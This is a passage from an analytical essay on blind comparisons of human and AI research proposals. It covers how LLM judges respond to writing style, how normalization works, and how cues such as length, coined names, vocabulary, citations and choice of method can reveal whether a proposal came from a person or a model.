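A judge can get a low SBI by giving everything the same score, so the measures have to be read together. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, did nearly that when it also received a fixed set of papers from the field. Its SBI was 0.078, and its SRR and AWR were both zero.

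These are the results for the four general-purpose judges when given only the idea. In the names of the smaller models, the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The judges differ so much that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. Qwen3.5-4B nearly always scored the better idea higher, even when the weaker one was written persuasively, although style moved its scores by 0.78 points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores changed greatly with style, and it almost never scored the better idea higher. Across these four judges and all three settings (no literature, a fixed set of papers, and papers retrieved for each idea), the averages were 0.566 for SBI, 0.504 for SRR and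 0.554 for AWR.

Giving the judges retrieved papers made them less sensitive to style, with the average SBI falling from 0.73 to 0.32. But the SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44, so the judges seem to have become less sensitive overall.

Telling the judges to allow for style, the easiest alternative to rewriting in a blind review, didn't help either. It left the average SBI at 0.581, slightly worse than before. A separate trained model that described each text's style to the judge did help, mainly with recognizing substance. It raised the SRR to 0.759 and the AWR to 0.899 but lowered the SBI only to 0.501.

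The SBI probably overstates the bias that matters for comparing ideas. Style affected clarity most, by 1.185 points, and feasibility next, by 0.702. A clarity score should depend on the writing, so the effect on clarity is hardly a bias. If these two figures belong to the same average of 0.566, the other three measures, including novelty, changed by only about 0.31 points on average. The verbose style also adds detail by design, and a judge may be right to reward detail in a plan. The SBI also leaves out the direction of a change, so it includes ordinary inconsistency in a judge's scoring.

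Even so, changes of style affect which ideas get chosen. They replaced 4.6% of the ideas in the top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30. On average, style-only changes moved an idea 1.94 places in a ranking, compared with 2.95 for changes of substance.

Every judge in this experiment was a model, so the results do not show how far human experts share this weakness. They do point to a gap in light normalization. The Stanford prompt would probably leave a promise of a "transformative new paradigm" unchanged because the wording is already formal, but such promises are close to the grand and novelty-seeking styles that influenced the model judges.

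Some evidence also suggests that judgments of quality can survive a heavy change of format. To test the ranking component of their agent, Si and colleagues converted 1,200 conference submissions into the proposal format and asked models which paper in a pair had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 71.4% of the time, and GPT-4o 61.1%, so the converted texts kept some information that correlated with acceptance. The comparison can't show how much was lost, since there is no matching figure for the original papers. The models might also have remembered some of those papers.

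### Honest flags of open questions

In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, the notes on open design choices that lowered IdeaSpark's rank by about one place in the pilot come from a step that explains how to build each part of the method. If an important detail would be a guess, this step records it as a decision for the author.

The loss was large relative to the differences between the systems. In the pilot, IdeaSpark scored below plain Opus 4.8, the same underlying model without any special workflow, when the notes were left in, and above it when they were removed. In the main experiment, without the notes, IdeaSpark averaged 3.87 on a scale where first place earns 4 points and last place earns 1, and plain Opus 4.8 averaged 2.56. If the pilot is a good guide, keeping the notes would have removed most of that 1.31-point lead. The pilot was small and used an automated judge, so the size of the loss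 is very uncertain. The researchers were also deciding how to treat their own system, IdeaSpark.

These notes are a matter of style when a competing proposal has the same gap but doesn't mention it. The note then reflects only a difference in candor, and removing it puts the two proposals on equal terms. But if the competing proposal has settled the question, removing the note hides a real weakness from the judge. Adding the missing notes to every proposal instead would preserve more information, but it would require an expert to judge each plan.

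Human researchers write such notes as well. One might write that they haven't decided whether to sample five answers or twenty. The Stanford rules would keep that remark because it is content. If people admit open questions more often than the agent does, reviewers may give the human ideas lower scores for this honesty, and light normalization won't prevent it.

### The objection from clear writing

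A critic could argue that normalization erases real differences in quality. To write up a method clearly, an author has to decide what happens first, what each term means and what the experiment would show. A muddled paragraph is often muddled because the author hasn't made those decisions. If normalization smooths out such paragraphs and flattens unusually clear ones, it removes real evidence of which ideas are weak and which are strong.

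The objection seems right when all the authors are human, but much weaker when one of them is a model. A researcher who writes clearly about a difficult method has usually understood it. A language model writes fluently about good and bad methods alike, so its fluency is weak evidence of the quality of its ideas. Reviewers who have learned to trust clear prose from colleagues would be applying that trust where it isn't warranted.

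A faithful normalizer makes sentences more fluent without making the plan more specific, because specificity is part of the idea. If the original doesn't say how to compute the weighted sum, the rewritten version shouldn't either, so reviewers can still object to the omission. But fluency and specificity can't always be separated. Sometimes a sentence is ambiguous only because of its grammar, and the normalizer has to pick a reading to correct it, which may settle a question the author never considered.

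Before choosing a normalizer, researchers have to decide whether their study measures ideas or proposals. A funding agency deciding whose applications to support is judging proposals, and has good reason to leave the writing as it is. A laboratory looking for its next project cares about the idea, since its own people will develop and write up whatever it picks. The Stanford review form covers both. Its novelty score is based on how the idea compares with existing work, while its feasibility score depends on whether the planned experiments are sound. Normalization is easier to defend for novelty scores than for feasibility scores.

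A study could also collect scores for both versions. Some reviewers would see the original write-ups and others the normalized ones, with human and AI ideas in each group. Comparing the gap between human and AI scores across the two groups would show how much the rewriting changed it, but not whether the cause was lost content, lost polish or better blinding.

The obstacle is that individual scores are noisy. In the Stanford study, novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8, and there were 119 reviews of human ideas and 109 of the agent's top-ranked ones. Collecting as many reviews of the original write-ups would take 228 more, which would cost $5,700 at the study's rate of $25 each. The estimated change in the gap would still have a 95% margin of error of about ±0.65 points. The experiment could detect a normalizer that created or concealed the whole 0.80-point gap, but it could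 easily miss an effect half that size.

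## Traces of the source in formatting, phrasing and citations

A surface cue helps raters only if it is more common with one source than with the other and survives the rewriting. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such a cue should move a rater's opinion. For a cue *c*,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid c)}{P(\text{human} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{AI})}{P(c \mid \text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}$$

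The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a cue appears in 60% of AI proposals and 20% of human ones, the ratio is 3, and a rater who began with even odds should now think an AI source three times as likely as a human one. The ratios of several cues multiply if the cues are independent, but they often aren't. For example, length and telltale words are related, because a longer text has more room for such words.

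### Length and layout

AI proposals in the Stanford study averaged 1,186 words, against 902 for human ones. Si and colleagues don't note in their table of lengths whether they counted words before or after the rewriting. They probably counted the original texts, because the table lists the human word counts next to the hours that writers spent, and they treat both as signs of effort. The timing shouldn't matter much, because the normalizer could hardly shorten anything.

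The gap probably arises because adding text takes human writers more effort. They received a fixed $300 and spent 5.5 hours on average, so each additional test case meant more work for the same pay, whereas a model can easily fill in every part of a template.

Length separates the two sources fairly well. The standard deviations were 254 words for human ideas and 234 for AI ideas. If the lengths roughly follow bell curves, about 73% of AI proposals and 29% of human ones had more than 1,044 words, so AI proposals were about 2.5 times as likely to be that long. A rater who labeled everything above that length AI and everything below it human would be right about 72% of the time. Given one proposal of each kind, a rater who guessed that the longer one was the AI's would be right about 80% of the time. Very short proposals are the easiest to identify, because no AI proposal had fewer than 706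 words. The shortest human one had 444, and roughly a fifth of human proposals would fall below 706 under the same bell curve assumption.

All this assumes that the rater knows AI proposals run longer. The Stanford reviewers did not have this information, and each wrote fewer than four reviews on average, so they had little chance to learn it during the study. A reviewer might just as easily expect AI proposals to be short and generic.

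Layout is easier to even out, except in the method section, which the Stanford normalizer left unchanged. The example given to both the writers and the agent describes its method as four numbered steps, each with a name in bold. A model will probably copy that pattern more faithfully than a researcher who already has her own way of explaining things. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2025) avoids comparing published papers directly with model-written ideas, because differences in style and formatting would have revealed the source. It therefore gives no estimate of how much layout alone reveals.

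### Coined names

The Stanford rules forbid renaming methods, so a proposal's title stays unchanged. Si and colleagues print four randomly sampled pairs of proposals, each with one human and one AI idea on the same topic. Readers can test how much a title reveals by guessing which one in each row of the table belongs to the AI idea. The likely answers follow the table.

| Topic | Title A | Title B |
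|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Modular Calibration for Long-form Answers | Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification: Calibrating LLM Confidence through Multi-Path Reasoning |
| Multilingual tasks | Linguistic Pivot Constellation: Enhancing Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Languages and Dialects | Translation with LLMs through Prompting with Long-Form Context |
| Factuality | Semantic Divergence Minimization: Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models through Iterative Concept Grounding | LLM Directed Retrieval Querying for Improving Factuality |
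| Coding | Autoprompting: Generate Diverse Few-shot Examples for Any Application | Temporal Dependency Unfolding: Improving Code Generation for Complex Stateful Systems |

The AI titles are probably B, A, A and B. Each opens with an abstract name of three or four words, followed by a colon and a verb ending in "-ing". The guess is safest for the multilingual pair, because the reviewer's complaint about a step called "Constellation Formation" appears among the faults of AI ideas. The other three guesses rest only on the style of the name. Si and colleagues reveal the sources in Appendix X of their paper. Even four correct answers would prove little, because random guessing would get all four right one time in sixteen.

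The agent's seed ideas show the same habit. All six that Si and colleagues print introduce a coined name with an acronym, such as "Contextual Confidence Oscillation (CCO)" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition (SFD)". The set-up probably encouraged this. The full example shown to the human writers has a whole sentence as its title ("Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models"), while the agent's example of a seed idea has only a name, "Chain-of-Verification Prompting". The agent also received the titles of all its earlier ideas and was told not to repeat them, so after a few hundred plain names for prompting methods, it may well have started borrowing terms from subjects such as quantum mechanics and fractals.

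Researchers also coin names, and "Autoprompting" is probably one of theirs, so only the kind of name is a cue. A stricter normalizer could replace every coined name with a description, as *IdeaTaste* does in its summaries. But sometimes the metaphor in the name is also part of the method. The seed idea "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" includes a prompt that asks the model to imagine itself in a superposition of several expert personas. Renaming the method would leave those personas in place, and removing them would change the method.

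Besides revealing the source, a grand method name might impress a reviewer who doesn't suspect AI and so raise the novelty score. Removing names would deal with both problems but would be somewhat inconvenient, since reviewers need a short way to refer to a method when they explain their scores.

### Favored words

Shahriar and colleagues tested whether vocabulary alone separates human from AI ideas. They collected 846 papers from five computer science conferences held between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out, and had language models extract each paper's research problem. Models then proposed their own solutions. For each pair, the same model wrote a three-paragraph summary of the paper's opening pages and another of the matching AI idea. These summaries normalize style more heavily than the Stanford edit, because little of the original wording can survive.

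A logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, still scored 77%, compared with about 50% for guessing. When applied to text, this method usually ignores word order and adds up a weight for each word that occurs, which is much like multiplying likelihood ratios. The words most closely tied to AI ideas included "hybrid", "adaptive", "dynamically", "intelligently", "advanced" and "transformer".

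The word "transformer" may reveal an idea's date more than its source. Researchers introduced this type of neural network in 2017, and it became standard over the following years. A researcher writing a paper in 2018 had less reason to use it than a model answering in 2025, and a researcher answering in 2025 might use the word as often as the model. The experiment can't separate the effects of date and source because all its human ideas are older than all its AI ideas.

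The word "adaptive" is decoration in "an adaptive framework for translation", and a normalizer could delete it, but in a method that changes its settings during training, it describes what the method does. Shahriar and colleagues print an AI idea that uses the word in this second sense, a scheme for training one model across many machines, and mark which words pushed a stronger classifier towards each source. "Adaptive", "framework", "regularized" and "stability" pushed it towards AI, while "federated" and "momentum", technical terms from the idea's field, pushed it towards human. This is only one text, but it suggests that general-purpose vocabulary reveals the source more than technical terms do. Further paraphrasing made the ideas much harder to classify, so at least some of the signal was in the wording.

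The Stanford seed ideas also repeat certain phrases. Four of the six printed ones propose something more "nuanced", and five describe existing methods as failing to capture something. These counts overstate how uniform the agent's writing was, because all six ideas are about uncertainty and three were included because they closely resemble the other three. Still, both phrases are formal enough to pass through the Stanford normalizer, so the rewriting hides the habits of human writers better than those of the model.

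A normalizer could also apply a list of banned words to every text. This would remove decorative uses of those words with little effort, but it would need an exception where a word describes the mechanism, and the cue would remain in those cases.

### Format and number of references

Citations can reveal the source through their format, their number, the works they refer to, and whether those works exist.

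Making the format uniform removes it as a cue, but the Stanford rule of deleting only numbered citations could create a new cue in another study. *IdeaTaste* required its agents to cite with bracketed numbers, so the rule would delete every citation from their proposals but keep the citations in human proposals that cite by name. Converting all citations to one format before the rewriting would avoid this.

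The number of citations depends mostly on the instructions. None of the six Stanford seed ideas cites a paper by author name. Like the agent's example, they refer to "existing approaches" in general. Reviewers in the physics study by Liu and colleagues took missing citations as a sign of AI, which would fit a system like the Stanford agent. The agents in *IdeaTaste* had instructions to name the closest papers and explain how their proposal differs, so a text without references there might well point to a hurried researcher. A rater who applies the rule "no citations means AI" across studies could be wrong more often than right.

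Published papers are a poor guide to how many references a proposal should have. The human papers in *IdeaTaste* cite an average of 18 to 26 earlier works, depending on the area, and this counts only works in the study's own collection. A two-page proposal would normally cite far fewer.

### The papers models prefer to cite

Several recent studies find that language models favor well-known papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the references people chose with those models filled in, grouped by the purpose of the citation. For the same purpose, models cited papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. The ratio was 4.45 for DeepSeek and about 3.6 for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0. Models also cited papers by smaller teams. The citation gap varied with the purpose. When people contrasted their claim with someone else's, they tended to choose more recent and less cited work, at 322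 citations. If this carries over to proposals, a sentence that begins "unlike earlier work" may help reveal the source, because a researcher would be more likely than a model to cite a recent competing paper instead of a well-known older one.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models. The real references had median citation counts ranging from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5-nano, compared with field medians of 50 to 100. That comparison exaggerates the difference between models and people, because researchers don't cite papers at random either. *Citing Less Critically* gives a figure of 322 citations for the kind of human citation that favors less famous work, which is already well above these field medians. Open-access papers made up 77% to 92% of the models' real references, possibly because such papers are so common in training data.

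The recency and titles of cited papers may matter too. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that in large-scale experiments by Algaba and colleagues, models favored highly cited papers and more recent papers with shorter titles from prestigious venues.

Fame can't be the whole explanation, because models' citation choices overlap even when the prompt hides how famous each paper is. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each prompt gave a model 30 of them, chosen at random, and let it cite at most ten. The prompts kept the real titles and abstracts but used invented author names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts.

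All eleven models tended to cite the same papers. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of the citations, compared with the 15.6% expected if the models had chosen at random from the same panels. Between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers were never cited, although each had appeared in about 30 panels. A single pattern of preference accounted for roughly 70% of the variation across models, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same one.

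Eight human experts did the same task on 53 of the panels and showed no comparable pattern. Their favorite tenth received 18.9% of the citations, against 18.7% for random choice on those panels. The models had written short texts around their citations while the experts only picked papers, so Alemohammad and colleagues reran the models with picking alone, and the concentration remained. One expert completed 41 of the 53 panels, which weakens the comparison. Even one person with steady tastes should have produced some concentration, so this expert may have weighed each panel afresh or chosen without much thought.

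These preferences are a weak cue for a rater who sees only one proposal. In a list of ten references, a model would include two or three of its twelve favorites, compared with one or two if it chose at random. The cue is stronger when a rater sees several AI proposals on the same topic that repeatedly cite the same papers. It is also stronger when the number of references is limited. In trial runs without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no visible preference. A proposal with room for five references may therefore reveal more about its source than one with fifty.

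No style rule touches the choice of works, and changing which papers a proposal cites would misrepresent what its author had read.

### Citation matching in IdeaTaste

*IdeaTaste* compares what AI agents read with what whole research communities read. Agents built on six language models wrote proposals after searching literature published up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which learn to predict how an environment changes) and automated research. The comparison group is the papers that people published in the same areas from January to August 2026, between 1,136 and 5,188 per area.

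Each agent had at most 20 steps for planning, searching and writing, and could cite only papers it had retrieved. Under the four conditions, some agents were given only their area, some a topic, some statistics on which tasks and methods were common, and some access to earlier agents' proposals. The agents wrote 300 proposals for each combination of model, area and condition.

The citation measure starts from the overlap between two reference lists. If $C(d)$ is the set of papers from the frozen literature that document *d* cites, the Jaccard similarity of a human paper *h* and an AI proposal *a* is

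$$J(h,a) = \frac{|C(h) \cap C(a)|}{|C(h) \cup C(a)|}$$

The similarity between two reference lists is the number of works that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If a proposal cites four papers and a human paper cites six, with two in common, the similarity is 2/8, or 0.25.

Each document is then matched with its closest counterpart on the other side. With *A* for the set of proposals and *H* for the set of human papers, the two averages are

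$$J_{A \to H} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{h \in H} J(h,a), \qquad J_{H \to A} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \max_{a \in A} J(h,a)$$

and the final score is their harmonic mean:

$$M_{\text{cite}} = \frac{2\, J_{A \to H}\, J_{H \to A}}{J_{A \to H} + J_{H \to A}}$$

The score needs both directions because agents could do well in the first by writing 300 proposals whose citations all resemble those of one popular paper. Most human papers would then have no close match, so the agents might score 0.30 in the first direction but 0.03 in the second. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.165, but the harmonic mean is about 0.055.

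Human papers don't match one another perfectly either, so *IdeaTaste* also scores the 2026 papers against each other. This human level ranges from 16.4% to 20.8%, depending on the area. The agents scored between 1.9% and 7.7%, averaging about 26% of the human level, and no group of 300 proposals reached half of it. For scale, two lists of 20 references have a similarity of 18% to 21% if they share six or seven papers, and about 5% if they share two.

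Part of the shortfall could come from sample size, because a human paper can match thousands of other human papers but only 300 proposals. When the researchers enlarged some groups of proposals up to 17 times, to the size of the human set, matching rose slowly and leveled off well below the human level. Another explanation is harder to rule out. Research groups publish series of papers with overlapping reference lists, which probably raises the human level in a way independent agents could not imitate. *IdeaTaste* also acknowledges that some of the 2026 papers had help from language models, which would make the human papers and AI proposals more alike.

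When they had an assigned topic, four of the six models cited up to three times as diversely as the human community, by a measure that rewards lists of normal length with few repeated works, so the agents didn't simply read too little. Alemohammad and colleagues found that models shared favorites, which seems to conflict with this result, but they drew every panel from the same 120 papers, while the agents with assigned topics searched tens of thousands of papers from different starting points. Models may cite diversely when their instructions give them different starting points and still favor the same papers when choosing from the same set. The diversity measure also favors small groups, since 300 proposals are less likely to repeat one another's references than several thousand papers are.

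A low matching score describes a whole population, so a rater can't use it to classify a single proposal, which can cite unusual papers for good reasons. The raters in *IdeaTaste* saw no reference lists, so they couldn't have used this cue.

### Invented references

An invented reference is the strongest citation cue, since people rarely make up a paper. It is also the cue that better systems avoid most easily. In *IdeaTaste*, agents could cite only papers from their own search results. When Alemohammad and colleagues showed models the papers to choose from, even the worst model invented at most 1.2% of its references on average. At that rate, if each list had ten references, at most about one list in eight would contain an invented one.

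Models that cite from memory do worse, and among them, those that invent more references seem to favor famous papers less. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 invented references most often, and their real references were the least famous. The GPT-5 models in the test favored famous papers most. A model that mostly cites widely cited works has to guess less often, so removing one of these cues may strengthen the other.

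Raters discover an invented reference only if they look it up, and some probably would. The Stanford review form encouraged reviewers to search for related work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea was not new. A normalizer that only rewrites text cannot check whether a cited paper exists. Researchers would have to check that separately, in both human and AI proposals, because people also get authors and years wrong. How to handle the invented references is less obvious. Deleting them hides the source, but it also hides a real fault if the proposal's argument relies on the nonexistent paper.

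### The cost of deleting references

Deleting all references would remove every citation cue, but it would also remove evidence that reviewers need to judge novelty, which depends on how an idea compares with earlier work. On the Stanford form, reviewers who gave a low novelty score were asked to name similar papers. A proposal that cites the most similar earlier paper and explains the difference gives them a starting point. Without that citation, they have to find the paper themselves, and the average review took only 32 minutes.

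Deleting references is unlikely to affect both sources equally. Suppose a researcher cites three close papers and explains how her method differs from each, while a model proposes a similar method and cites only a famous survey. With the references, reviewers can see that the researcher knows the field and that the model missed the relevant work. Without them, both ideas look equally new to a reviewer who doesn't know those three papers. Deletion would then favor the source with the weaker grasp of the literature and hide part of the difference the comparison was meant to measure.

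Removing references also makes the text around them less specific. When "We use the same test as Doe et al." becomes "we use a standard test", a reviewer can no longer tell whether the experiment is feasible.

As a compromise, the study's organizers could replace each proposal's references with a list they prepare themselves. The same search program could find the ten closest earlier papers for every idea, human or AI, and print them in one format. Reviewers would then have comparable evidence for all proposals, and the number and choice of references, and whether they are real, would no longer reveal the source. Reviewers would still lack the author's own account of how the idea differs from earlier work, so this method is better suited to testing whether ideas are new than whether their authors know the field. It also works less well for vague proposals, because a list of ten loosely related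 papers could make a generic idea look new, much as the automated search did in *ResearchStudio-Idea*.

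## Traces of the source in the choice of topic and method

Rewriting a proposal can't hide its topic. If language models favored some topics and researchers favored others, raters could guess the source from the topic alone. Si and colleagues prevented this by including as many AI ideas as human ideas on each of their seven topics, which they took from the calls for papers of recent conferences.

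Limiting the study to prompting methods probably removed other differences too. Everyone had to propose a method and describe a test case where an existing method fails and the new one succeeds. A researcher who would rather have built a dataset or explained a known failure had to propose a method instead.

Even so, a writer given a topic like uncertainty has to choose a problem, a likely cause, a method and a test, and humans and models can differ in all of these choices. For example, one writer might ask a model how confident it is, while another might compare several of its answers.

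Shahriar and colleagues matched the two sides more closely by giving models the research problem from each human paper. This leaves fewer cues, but the study can no longer measure how well each side chooses problems, which it might want to do because choosing a good problem is a large part of research, and if it matched the methods as well, it would have nothing left to compare.

### Shared problems and different methods

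Matching human and AI ideas by problem would probably not remove the largest difference between them, because in *IdeaTaste*, AI agents came closer to human researchers in their problems and motivations than in their approaches and research plans.

The comparison uses the benchmark's five summary fields. For each human paper from 2026, a search program finds the five most similar AI proposals, and a language model judges field by field whether any of them agrees with the paper. Rare agreements count for more. If a fraction *p* of human papers agree with a similar human paper on some field, that field gets the weight

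$$w = -\log_2 p$$

A field has a weight of 1 if half of the papers agree on it and 4 if a sixteenth do. On this measure, the AI proposals averaged about 18% of the level that the human papers reached among themselves.

The table gives the percentage of human papers on machine learning systems that had a match in each field. The first column of figures compares them with other human papers, and the next two compare them with 300 proposals from agents that were assigned a topic, as in the Stanford study.

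| Field | Human papers | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 28.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| Motivation | 42.6% | 20.3% | 3.0% |
| Proposed approach | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Research plan | 7.2% | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Llama 4 Scout reached about 35% of the human level on problems, 22% on approaches and 13% on plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped from 6% on problems to under 1% on plans. Llama's pattern is less regular elsewhere; in code generation, for example, its plans matched 2.6% of human papers, compared with a human level of 3.6%.

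Timing may explain part of the gap. The agents could read only work published by the end of 2025, while someone writing a paper in the summer of 2026 could respond to a method from that spring.

In the table, 96% of the human papers had no match for their approach among the other human papers, so an unfamiliar approach is not in itself a sign of AI. A useful cue would be a kind of approach that one source prefers. *IdeaTaste* gives two examples that hint at such a preference. The first concerns mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, called experts. Fetching experts from slower memory takes time. A human paper fine-tunes the component that picks the experts so that it reuses recent ones. An AI proposal leaves the model unchanged and adds a system that predicts which experts it will need and fetches them early. The second example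 concerns models that must adapt to a changing environment. One AI proposal again adds components around an unchanged network, while the human paper adapts the network itself.

These are two selected cases, and in both, a second proposal from the same language model matched the human approach. So a preference for leaving the network unchanged could at most make one source more likely than the other.

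The agents also combined familiar tasks and methods differently from human researchers. In automated research, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents with assigned topics and access to one another's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods in the human papers, weighted by how common they were, but only about half of the task-method pairings.

### Combining existing work and proposing null results

The type of contribution may be a stronger cue. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 published papers with those of nine models. For each paper, the models received the titles and abstracts of four to eight closely related earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini assigned every idea one of seven reasons for doing the research and one of seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers. Cohen's kappa,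 which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.84 for the reasons and 0.81 for the methods.

AI ideas were more often about connecting existing work than human ideas were. A need to link separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas but 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Methods that combine or unify existing approaches (synthesis) accounted for 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas.

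Chen and colleagues summarize such differences as a total variation distance. If *P*(*c*) and *Q*(*c*) are the shares of human and AI ideas with the label *c*, the distance is

$$T = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |P(c) - Q(c)|$$

It is 0 when both sources use the labels equally often and 1 when they have no label in common. It also gives the best accuracy that a rater could reach from the label alone. With equal numbers of human and AI ideas, this is

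$$\frac{1 + T}{2}$$

The distance was 0.348 to 0.521 for the reasons and 0.211 to 0.391 for the methods. A rater who knew all the shares could therefore identify the source 67% to 76% of the time from the reason, or 61% to 70% from the kind of method.

The set-up may exaggerate the models' tendency to combine papers. Asking a model to find gaps across a handful of papers encourages it to connect them, while the human authors had read much more and could also draw on their own failed experiments. The Stanford agent's set-up was somewhat similar, since each idea prompt included ten randomly chosen papers on the topic. Its ideas may have leaned towards combination for the same reason.

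A null hypothesis, which says that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated, suggests a human source. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models propose hypotheses for puzzles taken from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. People rarely proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including two systems that could search the web, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learned this from a literature that seldom includes null results.

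Such a rare cue helps raters very little. Suppose 4% of human ideas and 1% of AI ideas were null hypotheses. A null hypothesis would then be four times as likely to come from a human as from an AI, but a rater who relied on this cue alone would be right only 51.5% of the time. Null hypotheses would have been even rarer in the Stanford study, because the template required a method that was supposed to work.

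### What several proposals reveal together

A habit that is hard to see in one proposal can become obvious once a reader has seen five. The Stanford agent was told to avoid repeats, but only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct. Si and colleagues found the repeats by comparing embeddings, and discarded ideas with a similarity above 0.8, a threshold they chose after looking at examples.

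Reviewers never saw the discarded duplicates, but ideas just below the similarity threshold can still resemble one another. A reviewer with up to seven proposals could notice that three take the same kind of approach and suspect a shared source, even without knowing beforehand what AI ideas look like. There is no comparable figure for human ideas, though, and four thousand ideas from researchers on a single topic would also contain many repeats.

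Such evidence can add up quickly when a rater sees several ideas from one source. In the data of Chen and colleagues, 47.1% of the ideas from the model with the lowest rate connected separate lines of work, against 12.1% of human ideas. At these rates, a rater who sees a single idea and guesses "AI" whenever it connects separate lines of work would be right about 68% of the time. A rater who sees five ideas from one source and guesses "AI" when at least two are of this kind would be right about 83% of the time, assuming the ideas are independent. Studies should therefore mix the sources within each reviewer's batch, as the Stanford study did, and avoid labels such as "system A" that reveal which proposals belong together.

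How much a system repeats itself depends on the model and its instructions. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from models without a reasoning step were the most alike, while those from reasoning models varied more. *IdeaTaste* measures diversity as the weighted fraction of a proposal's fields that none of its closest neighbors share. The human papers scored 84% to 88%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored only 13% to 19% when its agents knew only their research area, and 52% to 63% when they had assigned topics and could read one another's proposals. Another model, K2 Horizon, scored 77% to 83% with assigned topics, so repetition may be a much weaker cue for some systems.

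### Five rounds of paraphrasing

To find out whether ideas remain recognizable when their wording keeps changing, Shahriar and colleagues put their human and AI ideas through five rounds of rewriting. The first round produced the three-paragraph summaries from which a simple word-based classifier could already identify the source. In each later round, language models rewrote the texts in four ways:

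- as a general paraphrase
- in plain language for non-experts
- as a very brief summary
- as a detailed technical breakdown

No text went through the same kind of rewriting twice in a row, and the same model always rewrote both a human idea and its AI counterpart. The full set contained 28,764 texts. All versions of the ideas for a given research problem went into either the training data or the test data, so a classifier couldn't score well by recognizing an idea from the training data.

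The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's AI labels that are correct with the share of AI texts it finds. The score is averaged over the AI and human classes, and random guessing would score about 50. BigBird, a language model suited to long texts, received the research problem along with the idea and scored highest in every round.

| Round | Trained on this round only | Trained on all rounds |
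|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 70.9 | 72.2 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 67.2 |
| 5 | 63.2 | 64.9 |

The rewriting gradually removed content as well as wording, so the classifiers did not necessarily rely mostly on wording. The prompts required complete fidelity, yet they also called for only the main idea, without earlier work or results.

One example of this effect in the paper concerns the lack of realistic data for training models to write programs from a few examples. The human paper cuts small subprograms out of solutions from programming competitions and uses the competitions' tests to produce examples. The AI idea gathers C++ projects from public code repositories and has experts check the resulting tasks. After one plain-language rewrite, the human version still mentions the competitions and the tests, but the AI version loses almost all of its method and proposes little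 more than a large and varied collection of C++ tasks. A rater would find this text harder to classify, but would also have very little left to evaluate. Across the experiment, the plain-language versions scored about 3 points below the average.

The drop from 92.3 to between 63 and 65 therefore doesn't show that human and AI ideas are nearly the same in content. The remaining score doesn't prove that they differ because of their source either, since the human ideas come from papers published from 2017 to 2021 and are all older than the AI ones. Paraphrasing might remove the word "transformer", but it preserves the choice between a transformer and an older type of network, because that choice is part of the method. A classifier could use this difference without learning anything about how people and models generate ideas.

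A second problem may have the opposite effect, making the two sets more alike. The models had probably seen many of these papers in training and may sometimes have proposed the paper's own solution. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Using papers newer than the models would solve both problems, but then some of the human ideas might have come from an AI. With the existing data, a useful first check would be to train a classifier to distinguish 2017 papers from 2021 papers. If it succeeded after five rounds of paraphrasing, the date would be a serious rival explanation.

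### Detecting ideas instead of wording

Rajendhran and colleagues tested their detector IdeaLens by varying how much of a text's plan came from a person while a language model did all the writing. They started from 500 web documents, of which 237 were human and 263 AI-generated. A model wrote six new versions of each document from increasingly detailed instructions, and IdeaLens judged an outline of every version. These are the results for the human originals:

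| What the writing model received | Versions flagged as AI |
|---|---|
| Document type, subject and length | 94.9% |
| Also the genre, audience and tone | 91.1% |
| Also the main themes | 86.1% |
| Also the order of parts, such as an account or an evaluation | 78.9% |
| The themes and the full outline | 23.6% |
| The full outline, with an order to add nothing | 6.8% |

More detailed instructions alone do not explain the fall in IdeaLens's detection rate, because IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the versions at every level of detail when the plans came from the AI-generated documents. Pangram 4, which relies on wording, still flagged 92.4% of the versions that followed a complete human outline.

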